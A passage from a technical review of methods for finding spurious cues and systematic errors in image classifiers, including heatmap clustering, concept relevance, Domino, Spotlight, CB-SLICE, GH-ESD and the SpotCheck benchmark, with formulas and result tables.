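where $z$ is the average activation of the pictures without the cue. The formula leaves everything about $x$ unchanged except its position along $v$, which it sets to the average for clean pictures. If $v=(1,0)$, $z=(1,3)$ and $x=(5,2)$, the result is $(1,2)$.

The same direction can also add a cue. The team did this with a classifier for photographs of skin lesions, trained on the ISIC 2019 dataset, where colourful sticking plasters appear only beside benign moles called melanocytic nevi. Adding the plaster direction at a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "melanocytic nevus" from 0.51 to 0.94. A model that relies on plasters could classify a cancer as benign because there is a plaster next to it. In Adience, a collection of face photographs, shirt collars are common among the men and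 rare among the women. Adding the collar direction raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. The plasters and collars were already known problems, so these results are evidence about suppression and don't show that clustering can discover new cues.

This form of the test is partly circular, because any direction that raises the score of a class would seem to pass it. Anders and colleagues recognised the problem and drew heatmaps for the linear classifier to see which parts of a picture it used to detect the cue. The heatmaps at the late layer were precise for the plasters, but for the collars they also marked uncovered ears, which often appear in the same photographs. The direction therefore represented both collars and ears, so the change in probability cannot be attributed to collars alone.

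Delzer and Bender provide firmer evidence because they measured accuracy on new pictures, weighting each combination of class and cue equally. They applied the projective version, followed by some further training, to classifiers for all nine of their dataset versions. With correct labels for which pictures contained the cue, this average accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 27.5 percentage points. With labels from the heatmap clusters, it rose in all five cases where the clusters gave usable labels, by 1.1 to 25 points. The clusters were therefore accurate enough to support a repair, although the further training may account for part of the gain.

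### Clustering internal concepts

Male torsos appear in different places and poses, which makes them hard to compare using pixel heatmaps. Anders and colleagues therefore also clustered the relevance that reaches a network's hidden layers. The laptop lid and the mountain bike border separated best at the pixel level, while "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer. The team suggests that more complex cues stand out at deeper layers. Delzer and Bender found a similar pattern. Background brightness, the simplest of their cues, separated more clearly at an intermediate layer, while most of the others needed one of the last layers.

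Anders and colleagues tested whether oddities could be found directly in the activations, without explanations. They applied a method designed to detect backdoors to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants in training pictures while also changing their labels. The method perfectly identified the altered pictures when the team put a small grey patch on pictures from all classes and relabelled them "airplane". But it did no better than chance when the patch was on a quarter of the genuine aeroplane pictures. According to the team, a patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane, so its activations are not unusual. However, the experiment did not establish how much the network trained on these pictures used the patch, and a network that ignored it would give the same result.

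Concept relevance propagation, the method behind Delzer and Bender's clusters, gives a more detailed view of the network. A layer of an image classifier consists of many channels, each tending to respond to a particular kind of pattern. The method runs the backward pass described in the previous section but lets relevance flow only through a chosen set of channels. Choosing different channels might produce one heatmap for a smiling mouth and another for a watermark, even if the two overlap in the picture.

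In two cases the clusters exposed cues that Delzer and Bender had neither planted nor expected. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these were in the same class. In another dataset, the clusters grouped photographs of faces by background colour instead of by gender, the intended cue. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the classifiers' answers depended on either unplanted cue. Both cues also made the planted cue harder to find, and a study that scores methods only against planted cues would count both cases as failures.

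The work also took a lot of human effort. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, perhaps because some groups were much larger than others. Delzer and Bender had to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions, look at several versions of the plot and draw the clusters by hand in ViRelAy.

A single channel can respond to several unrelated things, and one concept can be spread over many channels. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a way to learn the groupings from data. For each class, the method takes 500 training pictures and samples 20 positions in each, which gives 10,000 activation vectors. It then divides the space of activations into a few subspaces, for example four. If $a$ is an activation vector and $c$ describes how strongly the output responds to each activation, the relevance of subspace $k$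 is

$$R_k=(U_k^{\top}a)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}c),$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the directions that span the subspace. These shares add up to the total relevance at that layer. The method adjusts the subspaces so that each is highly relevant for some pictures and none takes nearly all the relevance. For the class "zebra", the components included the animal's shape, its stripes and its surroundings.

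The researchers tested the components by removing the patches of a picture that each component marked as most relevant and measuring how quickly the classifier's score fell. A lower figure means a faster fall. On one version of VGG-16, the figure was 2.81 for the learned subspaces, 3.36 for an older method that matches channels to concepts people have labelled, and 4.07 for random subspaces. The components therefore mark parts of the picture that affect the classifier's score. The test does not measure whether they help a reviewer notice an unexpected cue.

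### Testing explanations when nobody has named the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person reading an explanation doesn't know what might be wrong. They planted one of three cues in one class of a training set: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays to be sorted by bone age, knee X-rays to be graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

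They also confirmed that the planting had worked by adding the cue to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes and counting how often the model switched to the class with the planted cue. A model counted as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The team tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution, in the form of heatmaps from four methods.
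- Concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies through example pictures.
- Training point ranking, which lists the training pictures that most influenced the model's answer on a given test picture.

The team compared the heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four heatmap methods.

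| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's heatmaps of tagged pictures, against an ideal heatmap showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound model's heatmaps of tagged pictures, against the same ideal | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Flawed against sound model, on pictures without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Flawed model's heatmaps of blurred pictures, against an ideal heatmap showing only the blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

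The first row shows that heatmaps can reveal a tag if the reviewer looks at a tagged picture. The second row shows false alarms, in which a sound model's heatmaps also highlighted the tag, although adding the tag rarely changed the model's answer. On the dog pictures, the heatmaps of the sound and flawed models were almost indistinguishable. With the simplest heatmap method, the sound model's heatmaps were even closer to the ideal (0.76) than the flawed model's (0.71). A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot conclude that the model depends on it. The last row shows that the heatmaps largely failed to mark the blur, even in pictures that contained it.

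The third row covers a reviewer who sees only pictures without the cue. If the flawed and sound models produce similar heatmaps there, the reviewer will have no reason to be suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no warning of the tag in this situation, but the scores don't clearly support this. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, close to their own range for weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. Two sound models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and without that comparison the scores are hard to interpret.

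When the team supplied the cues as concepts, concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the team supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for flawed and sound models did not differ significantly. Concept activation raised no false alarms on sound models. Training point ranking returned more training pictures with the cue when the test picture also contained it, so the reviewer again had to choose the right picture to examine.

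### The user study

Two hundred people then judged dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only half the groups about possible misleading cues. In a control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions.

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
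|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The figures are median ratings. Concept activation was the only kind of explanation that led people to reject the flawed model, and it did so only when they had been warned. People who saw heatmaps without a warning gave the flawed model a 3 and the sound model a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Heatmaps seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful of the flawed model, but a middling rating would not keep it out of use.

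*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on how well it detects a cue that nobody has named in advance, and argues that some types may be effective. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about the cue, but a user study is needed to find out whether people notice it.

Both the clustering work and the test by Adebayo and colleagues used images, so much remains untested for text transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in text classifiers and found that how well an attribution method worked depended on the task and the shortcut. That experiment assessed the attributions themselves, and there seems to be no comparable test of clustering them. The grid used for photographs could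 not be applied directly to text, because the fifth word of one sentence has no particular connection with the fifth word of another. Researchers would need to group relevance by word or by internal feature instead.

### Whether clustering changes the result

Adebayo and colleagues assume that people inspect heatmaps "one sample at a time". A defender of clustering can reply that spectral relevance analysis avoids this, because it processes every picture in a class, including those with the cue, and shows similar cases side by side. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* describes a further aid, an average heatmap for each group. It should then be less common for a reviewer never to see a picture with the cue.

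One of Delzer and Bender's observations supports this reply. In their simplest dataset, where the cue was the brightness of the background, heatmaps that looked poor often produced very clean clusters, because the heatmaps were consistent within a group and different between groups. Clustering might therefore detect a cue such as blur even when no single heatmap shows it clearly.

The false alarms are a harder problem. If a sound model's heatmaps highlight a tag whenever one is present, the tagged pictures will form a neat cluster for that model too, and the reviewer will see many misleading heatmaps that all show the same thing. The ImageNet study built its clusters with layer-wise relevance propagation, which was not among the four methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, so that method's false alarm rate may be different.

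No published study seems to have tested the reply directly. Adebayo and colleagues came closest, with a test of a method that cuts pictures into segments and clusters the segments, whereas spectral relevance analysis clusters explanations. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. In the experiments with planted cues by Anders and colleagues and by Delzer and Bender, the people judging the clusters already knew the cue. A direct test would repeat the user study with clusters in place of single heatmaps, and would include models that don't rely on such cues, to measure how often people wrongly infer a flaw from the clusters.

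## Domino: grouping a classifier's errors

Clustering heatmaps can produce a distinct group even when the model hardly depends on the cue they highlight. Slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes instead of from explanations such as heatmaps. If a classifier relies on a misleading cue, it will make mistakes on inputs where the cue doesn't match the right answer, so some of its errors should have something in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays by relying on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. These classifiers often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain.

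An error slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model does much worse. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that proposes error slices without a person specifying which properties to look for.

### The slice discovery problem

The input to the problem is a trained classifier $h$ and a dataset with correct labels. Write $S=1$ for examples that belong to a slice and $S=0$ for the rest. The classifier underperforms on the slice if

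$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=1]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=0]-\epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy and $\epsilon$ is a margin, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set to 10 percentage points.

The output is a set of slicing functions. Each function $\psi$ takes an example and its label, and returns 1 if the example belongs to the proposed group and 0 if it does not. The output succeeds if, for every true slice $S^{(u)}$, at least one function $\psi^{(v)}$ satisfies

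$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1\mid\psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big)>\beta$$

for some threshold $\beta$. This is a lenient standard. A function that picks out ten members of a slice of a thousand, and nothing else, passes. A method can also return many useless functions alongside the good ones without failing.

The groups must also be coherent, meaning that a person can say what their members have in common. Without this requirement, a method could solve the problem by putting all the model's mistakes in one group, which would have the lowest possible accuracy, but a reviewer would learn nothing from it.

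*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022), by the same team, describes looking for patterns in a classifier's errors without such a method. The team used ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier, to pick out cars among 50,000 validation pictures. It ranked a random picture of a car above a random picture without one 99.77% of the time, but still made 155 errors. The team found it difficult and slow to spot trends by scrolling through them. Several counted as errors only because a picture of a car had been mislabeled.

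### GEORGE and Spotlight

Two earlier methods search the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE, which compresses these activations to a few dimensions and clusters each class separately. They argue for using these activations because the classifier's prediction depends only on them. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of activations, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, so a large gap in accuracy means that the groups' activations are at least partly separated.

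Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on skin lesion photographs from the ISIC collection, where 48% of the benign pictures contain a coloured patch. Without labels for patches or biopsies, GEORGE separated the pictures with patches from those without. In 70% of runs it also produced a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's score for ranking malignant above benign lesions was 0.957 overall, 0.922 with the patch pictures excluded, and 0.875 on the lesions that needed a biopsy.

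The clusters were often far from pure. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a classifier of hair colour did badly on blond men. GEORGE always found a cluster containing at least 88% of the blond men, but they made up as little as 14% of that cluster. When the researchers clustered embeddings from BiT, a general-purpose image model, the cluster contained at least 68% of the blond men, and they made up at least 93% of it. BiT did not help on the other datasets, where the classifier's own activations seemed to contain important information.

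Spotlight does not try to divide up the whole dataset. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search for a single ball in activation space where the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, is as high as possible. An example with activations $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\big),$$

which is 1 at the centre $\mu$ and falls to 0 at a distance that depends on $\tau$. The algorithm adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum size. Without the minimum, the ball would shrink onto the single worst example. To find further groups, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

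Spotlight improved on sorting examples by loss when tested on a set of Amazon reviews. The highest-loss reviews were almost all mislabelled, whereas the first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the English-only model consistently classified as negative. The team also ran 600 trials in which they scrambled the labels of one of 60 subclasses, such as Chihuahuas. Spotlight usually found most of the affected pictures and included few others. GEORGE did worse because it clusters each class separately, and the scrambled labels had spread the pictures over several classes.

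### How Domino works

Domino has three steps: embedding the inputs, grouping them, and describing the groups in words.

For the first step, Domino uses a model that embeds inputs and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a racing car lies close to the words "a photo of a racing car". CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, does this for ordinary photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own embedding models for X-rays and for EEG recordings of brain activity, using doctors' reports as the paired text. Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, not its activations, so it can work on a model available only through a programming interface.

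The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from a fixed number of groups. Group $j$ has a share of the data, a bell curve over embeddings $Z$, a distribution over correct labels $Y$, and a distribution over the classifier's predictions $\hat Y$. The algorithm maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j}P(S^{(j)}=1)\,P(z_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)\,P(y_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)^{\gamma}.$$

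Domino alternates between estimating the probability that each example belongs to each group and updating the groups using those probabilities. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embeddings.

Domino uses the label and the prediction separately, which keeps different kinds of error apart. Spotlight's loss can be equally high for a missed car and for a truck mistaken for a car, while each Domino group tends to contain only one of these kinds of error. Eyuboglu and colleagues also considered adding the loss to the embedding as another coordinate, but found that this often failed, probably because the other coordinates outweighed it.

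The classifier does well on many of the fitted groups, so Domino fits 25 and keeps those where the distributions of labels and predictions differ most. This ranking relies on each group containing only one kind of error. If a group of ten pictures has five missed cars and five false detections, every prediction is wrong, but both the labels and the predictions are half "car", so the group scores zero. Domino reduces this risk by starting each group from examples with the same combination of label and prediction.

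The third step takes the average embedding of a group and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. If that class is cars, the subtraction removes what cars have in common and leaves what sets this group apart. Domino then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The phrases come from a prepared list, such as the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, so a property missing from the list can't appear in the description.

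On the car detector, Domino proposed groups including car interiors, racing cars, police vehicles, vintage trucks, and one with no apparent theme. The team checked the description "car interiors" by looking through the 15 pictures in the group, but did not test the classifier on new pictures of interiors. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* adds that how much a group matters depends on how the classifier is used. A sports broadcaster would care about racing cars, while a maker of self-driving cars might not mind if the classifier misses interiors.

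### What the weight does

A small example with 16 photographs, all correctly labelled "car", shows the effect of $\gamma$. Four parked cars have the embedding 0, four cars on the road have 2, and eight car interiors have 8. The classifier misses one parked car, one car on the road and four interiors. We want three groups.

To keep the arithmetic simple, put each photograph in exactly one group, and give all groups equal shares and bell curves of the same width. The best grouping then has the lowest penalty

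$$\tfrac12\sum_i (z_i-\mu_{g(i)})^2-\gamma\sum_i\log P(\hat y_i\mid g(i)),$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of photograph $i$ and $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the centre of that group. The label term drops out because all the labels are the same.

| Grouping | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars; cars on the road; interiors | **0** | 10.0 | 200.9 |
| Missed interiors; recognised interiors; all other cars | 4 | **8.5** | 94.0 |
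| All missed cars; recognised interiors; other recognised cars | 36.7 | 36.7 | **36.7** |

With a weight of zero, the best grouping is by topic and ignores the classifier's answers. With a weight of 1, the best grouping merges the two similar topics so that it can separate the missed interiors from the recognised ones, which gives a coherent error slice. With a weight of 20, it puts every missed car in one group, whatever the car looks like. On a dataset with hundreds of topics, such a group would have no common theme.

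The right weight depends on the embedding. Real embeddings have many coordinates, each of which adds to the distance term, so a given weight has less effect than it does here. The paper's experiments used a weight of 10. The published Domino code has separate weights for labels and predictions, both 1 by default. The team's walkthrough set both to 20 in one example and 40 in another. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower the weight if the groups look incoherent and raise it if the classifier does well on them. A person's impression of the groups therefore influences which groups the method proposes.

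### A benchmark of 1,235 settings

To measure how much slice discovery methods find, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 classifiers to do badly on known slices. Of these, 984 worked on natural images, 221 on chest X-rays and 30 on EEG recordings. There were three kinds of slice:

- **Rare slices** (202 settings): a subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlation slices** (706 settings): the label has a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with some other property, and the classifier does badly where the two disagree.
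- **Noisy-label slices** (327 settings): 1–30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong.

Correlation slices are the closest to Clever Hans strategies. In one example from the walkthrough, the team selected portraits so that neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, then trained a classifier to detect neckties. It correctly classified 99.1% of people without a tie, but only about half of the people without a tie who wore glasses. Domino produced a group whose ten most typical members all had glasses and no tie.

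The benchmark scores a method by precision-at-10, which here means the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. It scores only the proposed group that best matches the slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. For the natural images, the name or a synonym was among its top ten phrases for 57.4% of rare slices, 55.4% of correlation slices and 48.7% of noisy-label slices.

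The 36% may understate what Domino found, because the benchmark counts only planted flaws. To remove this problem, the team also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random. Scores were often higher on the simulated classifiers, though these classifiers also had larger drops in performance, which are easier to find.

The benchmark counts only the best-matching group, so it does not measure false alarms. A method that returns one good group and nine meaningless ones scores as well as a method that returns only the good one. The next section covers independent tests of how many of Domino's groups are real.

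The choice of embedding made a large difference, but the results only partly support using embeddings trained with text. With simulated classifiers on natural images, CLIP embeddings gave an average precision-at-10 of 0.57, 9 points higher than embeddings from BiT, a model trained on images alone. With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT performed equally well. Both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points, although the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain the smaller gap by saying that a classifier that relies on a cue probably represents the cue in its activations. The older approach of looking inside the classifier therefore works nearly as well for finding Clever Hans strategies.

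The mixture model's advantage also depended on the kind of slice. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, it scored 0.639, about twice as high as GEORGE's clustering step when both used CLIP embeddings. But on correlation slices it scored lower than a baseline that sorts examples by label and prediction. If a necktie detector relies on glasses, most of its false detections will be people with glasses, so the list of false detections is already close to the slice. Correlation slices make up 57% of the benchmark, and a reviewer might do as well on them by reading the false positives and false negatives as two separate lists.

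d'Eon and colleagues dispute the comparison with Spotlight. They found its performance inconsistent with their own experience and suspect that the learning rate was too low. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the default settings of the published code, including 1,000 optimisation steps, whereas d'Eon and colleagues used 5,000 in their own paper. The size of Domino's lead over Spotlight is therefore uncertain.

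### CB-SLICE: grouping errors by concept

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which has no connection to the classifier under study, so they may not explain why the classifier failed. For example, the missed cars in a group may all be shown from the inside, but the classifier may have missed them because the pictures were dark. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, and then compute an answer from those predictions.

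CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that most affect the answer on pictures the model got wrong. If $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present and $\hat y$ is the model's distribution over answers, the score of the concept is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y).$$

Here $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ is the distribution with the concept set to "absent", and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. The method then clusters the misclassified pictures by the model's predictions for the high-scoring concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that, if altered, would most change a picture's membership.

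Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known error slices. Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds, mostly in front of a matching background. MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. The table gives results for models that learned the concepts before the task. Each cell lists precision-at-10, then the share of the whole group that belonged to the true slice.

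| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 |

On Waterbirds, Domino's ten most typical pictures were nearly as good as CB-SLICE's, but most of the remaining pictures in Domino's groups did not belong there. Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE probably does better because it groups only wrongly classified pictures, without mixing in correctly classified ones.

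The method also found a fault that nobody had planted in the MNIST-Sum model, which systematically misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2 and so gave 5 instead of 6 as the sum of two threes. On Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background did not fully explain its errors. One group of misclassified land birds had "medium size" as a wrongly predicted concept, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds.

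For these explanations, somebody must supply a list of concepts before the search begins, including 112 for the birds. CB-SLICE can find an unexpected combination or confusion of listed concepts, but a watermark that nobody listed would not appear as an explanation. It also can't examine an ordinary network directly, and a concept bottleneck model trained on the same data may rely on different cues from the deployed model.

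### GH-ESD: writing the hypotheses first

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses Domino's order by writing the descriptions before forming the groups. It is for object detectors, which must locate each object in a picture. A language model describes situations in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others from captions that a vision-language model has written for a sample of the dataset. The vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit gets better.

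For a test, three researchers defined 21 error slices for object detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching examples to these and to 21 slices for image segmentation. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches through combinations of tags. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, of which 74% matched a true slice, and covered 90% of the true slices. HiBug2 proposed 3,666, of which 36% matched, and covered 71%. A reviewer checking every proposal would have found about 27 false ones from GH-ESD and about 2,350 from HiBug2.

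Two features of the test tend to raise these figures. The researchers corrected every detector error outside the defined slices, which left fewer stray errors to produce false alarms. They also used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write hypotheses and to judge whether the resulting slices matched the true ones, so its judgments may have been biased in favour of its own wording.

Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62 on their own, while those from the dataset reached 0.21. Most of the method's success therefore came from failures that a language model could guess without looking at the data. Finding these failures is useful to a developer who had not thought of them, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find a strategy nobody would have guessed.

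### Shortcuts that cause no errors

All these methods can find a strategy only if it causes errors in the data they examine. Suppose half of 10,000 pictures have the label "horse", half have a watermark, and the correlation between the two is $r$. The label and the watermark disagree on a share $(1-r)/2$ of the pictures, and a classifier that relies only on the watermark gets exactly these wrong. With a correlation of 0.8, the highest in Domino's benchmark, it makes 1,000 errors. The watermark in the opening example had a correlation of 0.96 with the horse label, which would leave 200 errors. With a correlation of 1, the classifier makes no errors, so labels and predictions agree in every group and Domino's ranking score is zero for all of them, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

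The most dependable shortcuts are therefore the hardest to find this way, although training reinforces them most. Heatmaps don't have this limitation, since they can mark a copyright tag in a picture that the classifier got right. d'Eon and colleagues warn that their method can show that a model has systematic errors but can't prove that it has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues likewise warn of a "false sense of security" and recommend standard tests on accurately labelled, representative data as well.

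Data in which the cue does not predict the label would expose the shortcut. In the official validation set of Waterbirds, for example, the backgrounds do not predict the type of bird. Konforti and colleagues replaced that set with pictures from the training set, arguing that the official set would leak information about the true slices. With that change, Domino's precision-at-10 on an ordinary network was 0.53, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so the validation data may not explain the whole gap. But somebody had to know about the backgrounds to build the balanced official set. If nobody suspects a shortcut, developers can only gather test data from as many sources as possible and hope that the cue fails in some of them.

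## SpotCheck and a user study: how much is found and how much is true

Even when a faulty strategy causes errors, a slice discovery method can miss them. It can also propose groups on which the model does no worse than usual. Domino's benchmark gives limited evidence about either problem, because each model had only one planted slice and only the best-matching group counted.

Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced two studies. The first, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, by Gregory Plumb and colleagues, introduced SpotCheck, a collection of synthetic test cases in which every error slice is known. In the second, Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at the proposed groups reach true conclusions about a model.

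### Synthetic images with known flaws

SpotCheck generates simple pictures that may contain a square, a rectangle, a circle or some text. Each object is normal-sized or small, blue or orange, and solid or striped. The background is white or grey, and plain or speckled. A neural network classifies each picture by whether it contains a square. Six to eight of these features vary within each dataset, and the rest stay fixed.

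An error slice is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a speckled background with an orange striped square and some text. Plumb and colleagues planted one to three slices in each network by mislabeling every training picture that matched. They kept the correct labels on the test pictures. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them, so there could be few other slices that the team didn't know about.

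Milder ways of planting slices were less reliable. When the team mislabelled half of the matching pictures, 36 of 50 networks learned all their intended slices. With 30% mislabelled, the highest rate in Domino's benchmark, 5 of 50 did. Leaving the matching pictures out of training never worked, because the networks recognised squares in them anyway.

To score a method, the team set both matching thresholds at 80%. A candidate belongs to a slice if at least 80% of its pictures come from that slice, and the method has found the slice if the candidates that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its pictures. Suppose a slice has 100 pictures, and a method returns two candidates of 50 pictures each, one with 45 from the slice and the other with 40. Both belong, and if they don't overlap they cover 85 of the slice's pictures, so the method has found it. A third candidate with 60 pictures,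 15 of them from the slice, doesn't belong, so it doesn't count toward the coverage.

These rules could penalise a correct answer if two slices were too similar. Suppose a network fails on every picture that has a circle or a grey background. One could describe its failures as "circle" and "grey without a circle", or equally well as "grey" and "circle on white". If the first pair is the official answer, a method that returns the second pair gets a discovery rate of zero. The "circle on white" pictures cover only half of the "circle" slice, and the "grey" pictures are split evenly between the two official slices. SpotCheck avoids this problem by requiring any two slices in a network to have opposite values on at least two features.

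### PlaneSpot

The team also introduced its own slice discovery method, PlaneSpot, which examines one class at a time. It compresses the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer to two dimensions, so each picture becomes a point on a map. For this it uses scvis, a program that biologists developed to tell cell types apart.

PlaneSpot scales the map so that both coordinates run from 0 to 1, then adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the points and chooses the number of clusters with a standard statistical criterion. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 30 errors among 40 pictures scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, so it ranks above a cluster with 10 errors among 10, which scores 10, and one with 60 errors among 400, which scores 9.

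Compressing the activations to two dimensions made the clustering work better, even though it discards a lot of information. In a test on 50 networks, the discovery rate was 0.85 with two dimensions, 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with sixteen.

### Discovery rates and false discovery rates

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow. Barlow uses a decision tree to split images by features from a separate image model. Each method could propose up to ten candidates for each of 100 networks. The team then planted slices in classifiers of real photographs from two public collections, COCO and OpenImages.

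| Method | Synthetic: discovery rate | Synthetic: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The low false discovery rates don't cover all the candidates. The team counted only the part of each method's list needed to reach its discovery rate, and left out networks where the method found nothing. A reviewer who read all ten candidates for every network would probably find more false ones.

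The team had also tuned each method on 20 other networks with known slices. During tuning, Domino's discovery rate varied between 0.48 and 0.72 depending on how much weight it gave to labels and predictions. PlaneSpot's fell from 0.95 to 0.57 when the team removed the confidence coordinate. Someone examining a real model has no known slices to tune against and might get much worse results.

Domino's weaker performance on the synthetic pictures seems to come mainly from its CLIP embedding. CLIP was trained on web images, which rarely resemble coloured squares on a speckled background. When Domino used the classifier's own activations instead, its discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

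*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the synthetic test with a subset of the features. Its method, InfEmbed, groups test examples by which training examples most affected the model's error on them. InfEmbed had a discovery rate of 0.91 and a false discovery rate of 0.15, compared with 0.85 and 0.07 for PlaneSpot. It may therefore find slightly more slices and raise more false alarms, but the reported uncertainty in its false discovery rate is very large.

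### Why several slices, or narrow ones, are harder to find

All four methods in the original comparison found a smaller share of the slices when a network had more of them, in large part because they merge slices. Suppose a candidate combines two slices of 50 pictures each. All 100 pictures are real errors, but each slice supplies only half of them, so the candidate matches neither. The method has missed both slices and produced a false candidate. This mistake can't happen when a network has only one slice, so benchmarks with one slice per model make the methods look better than they are.

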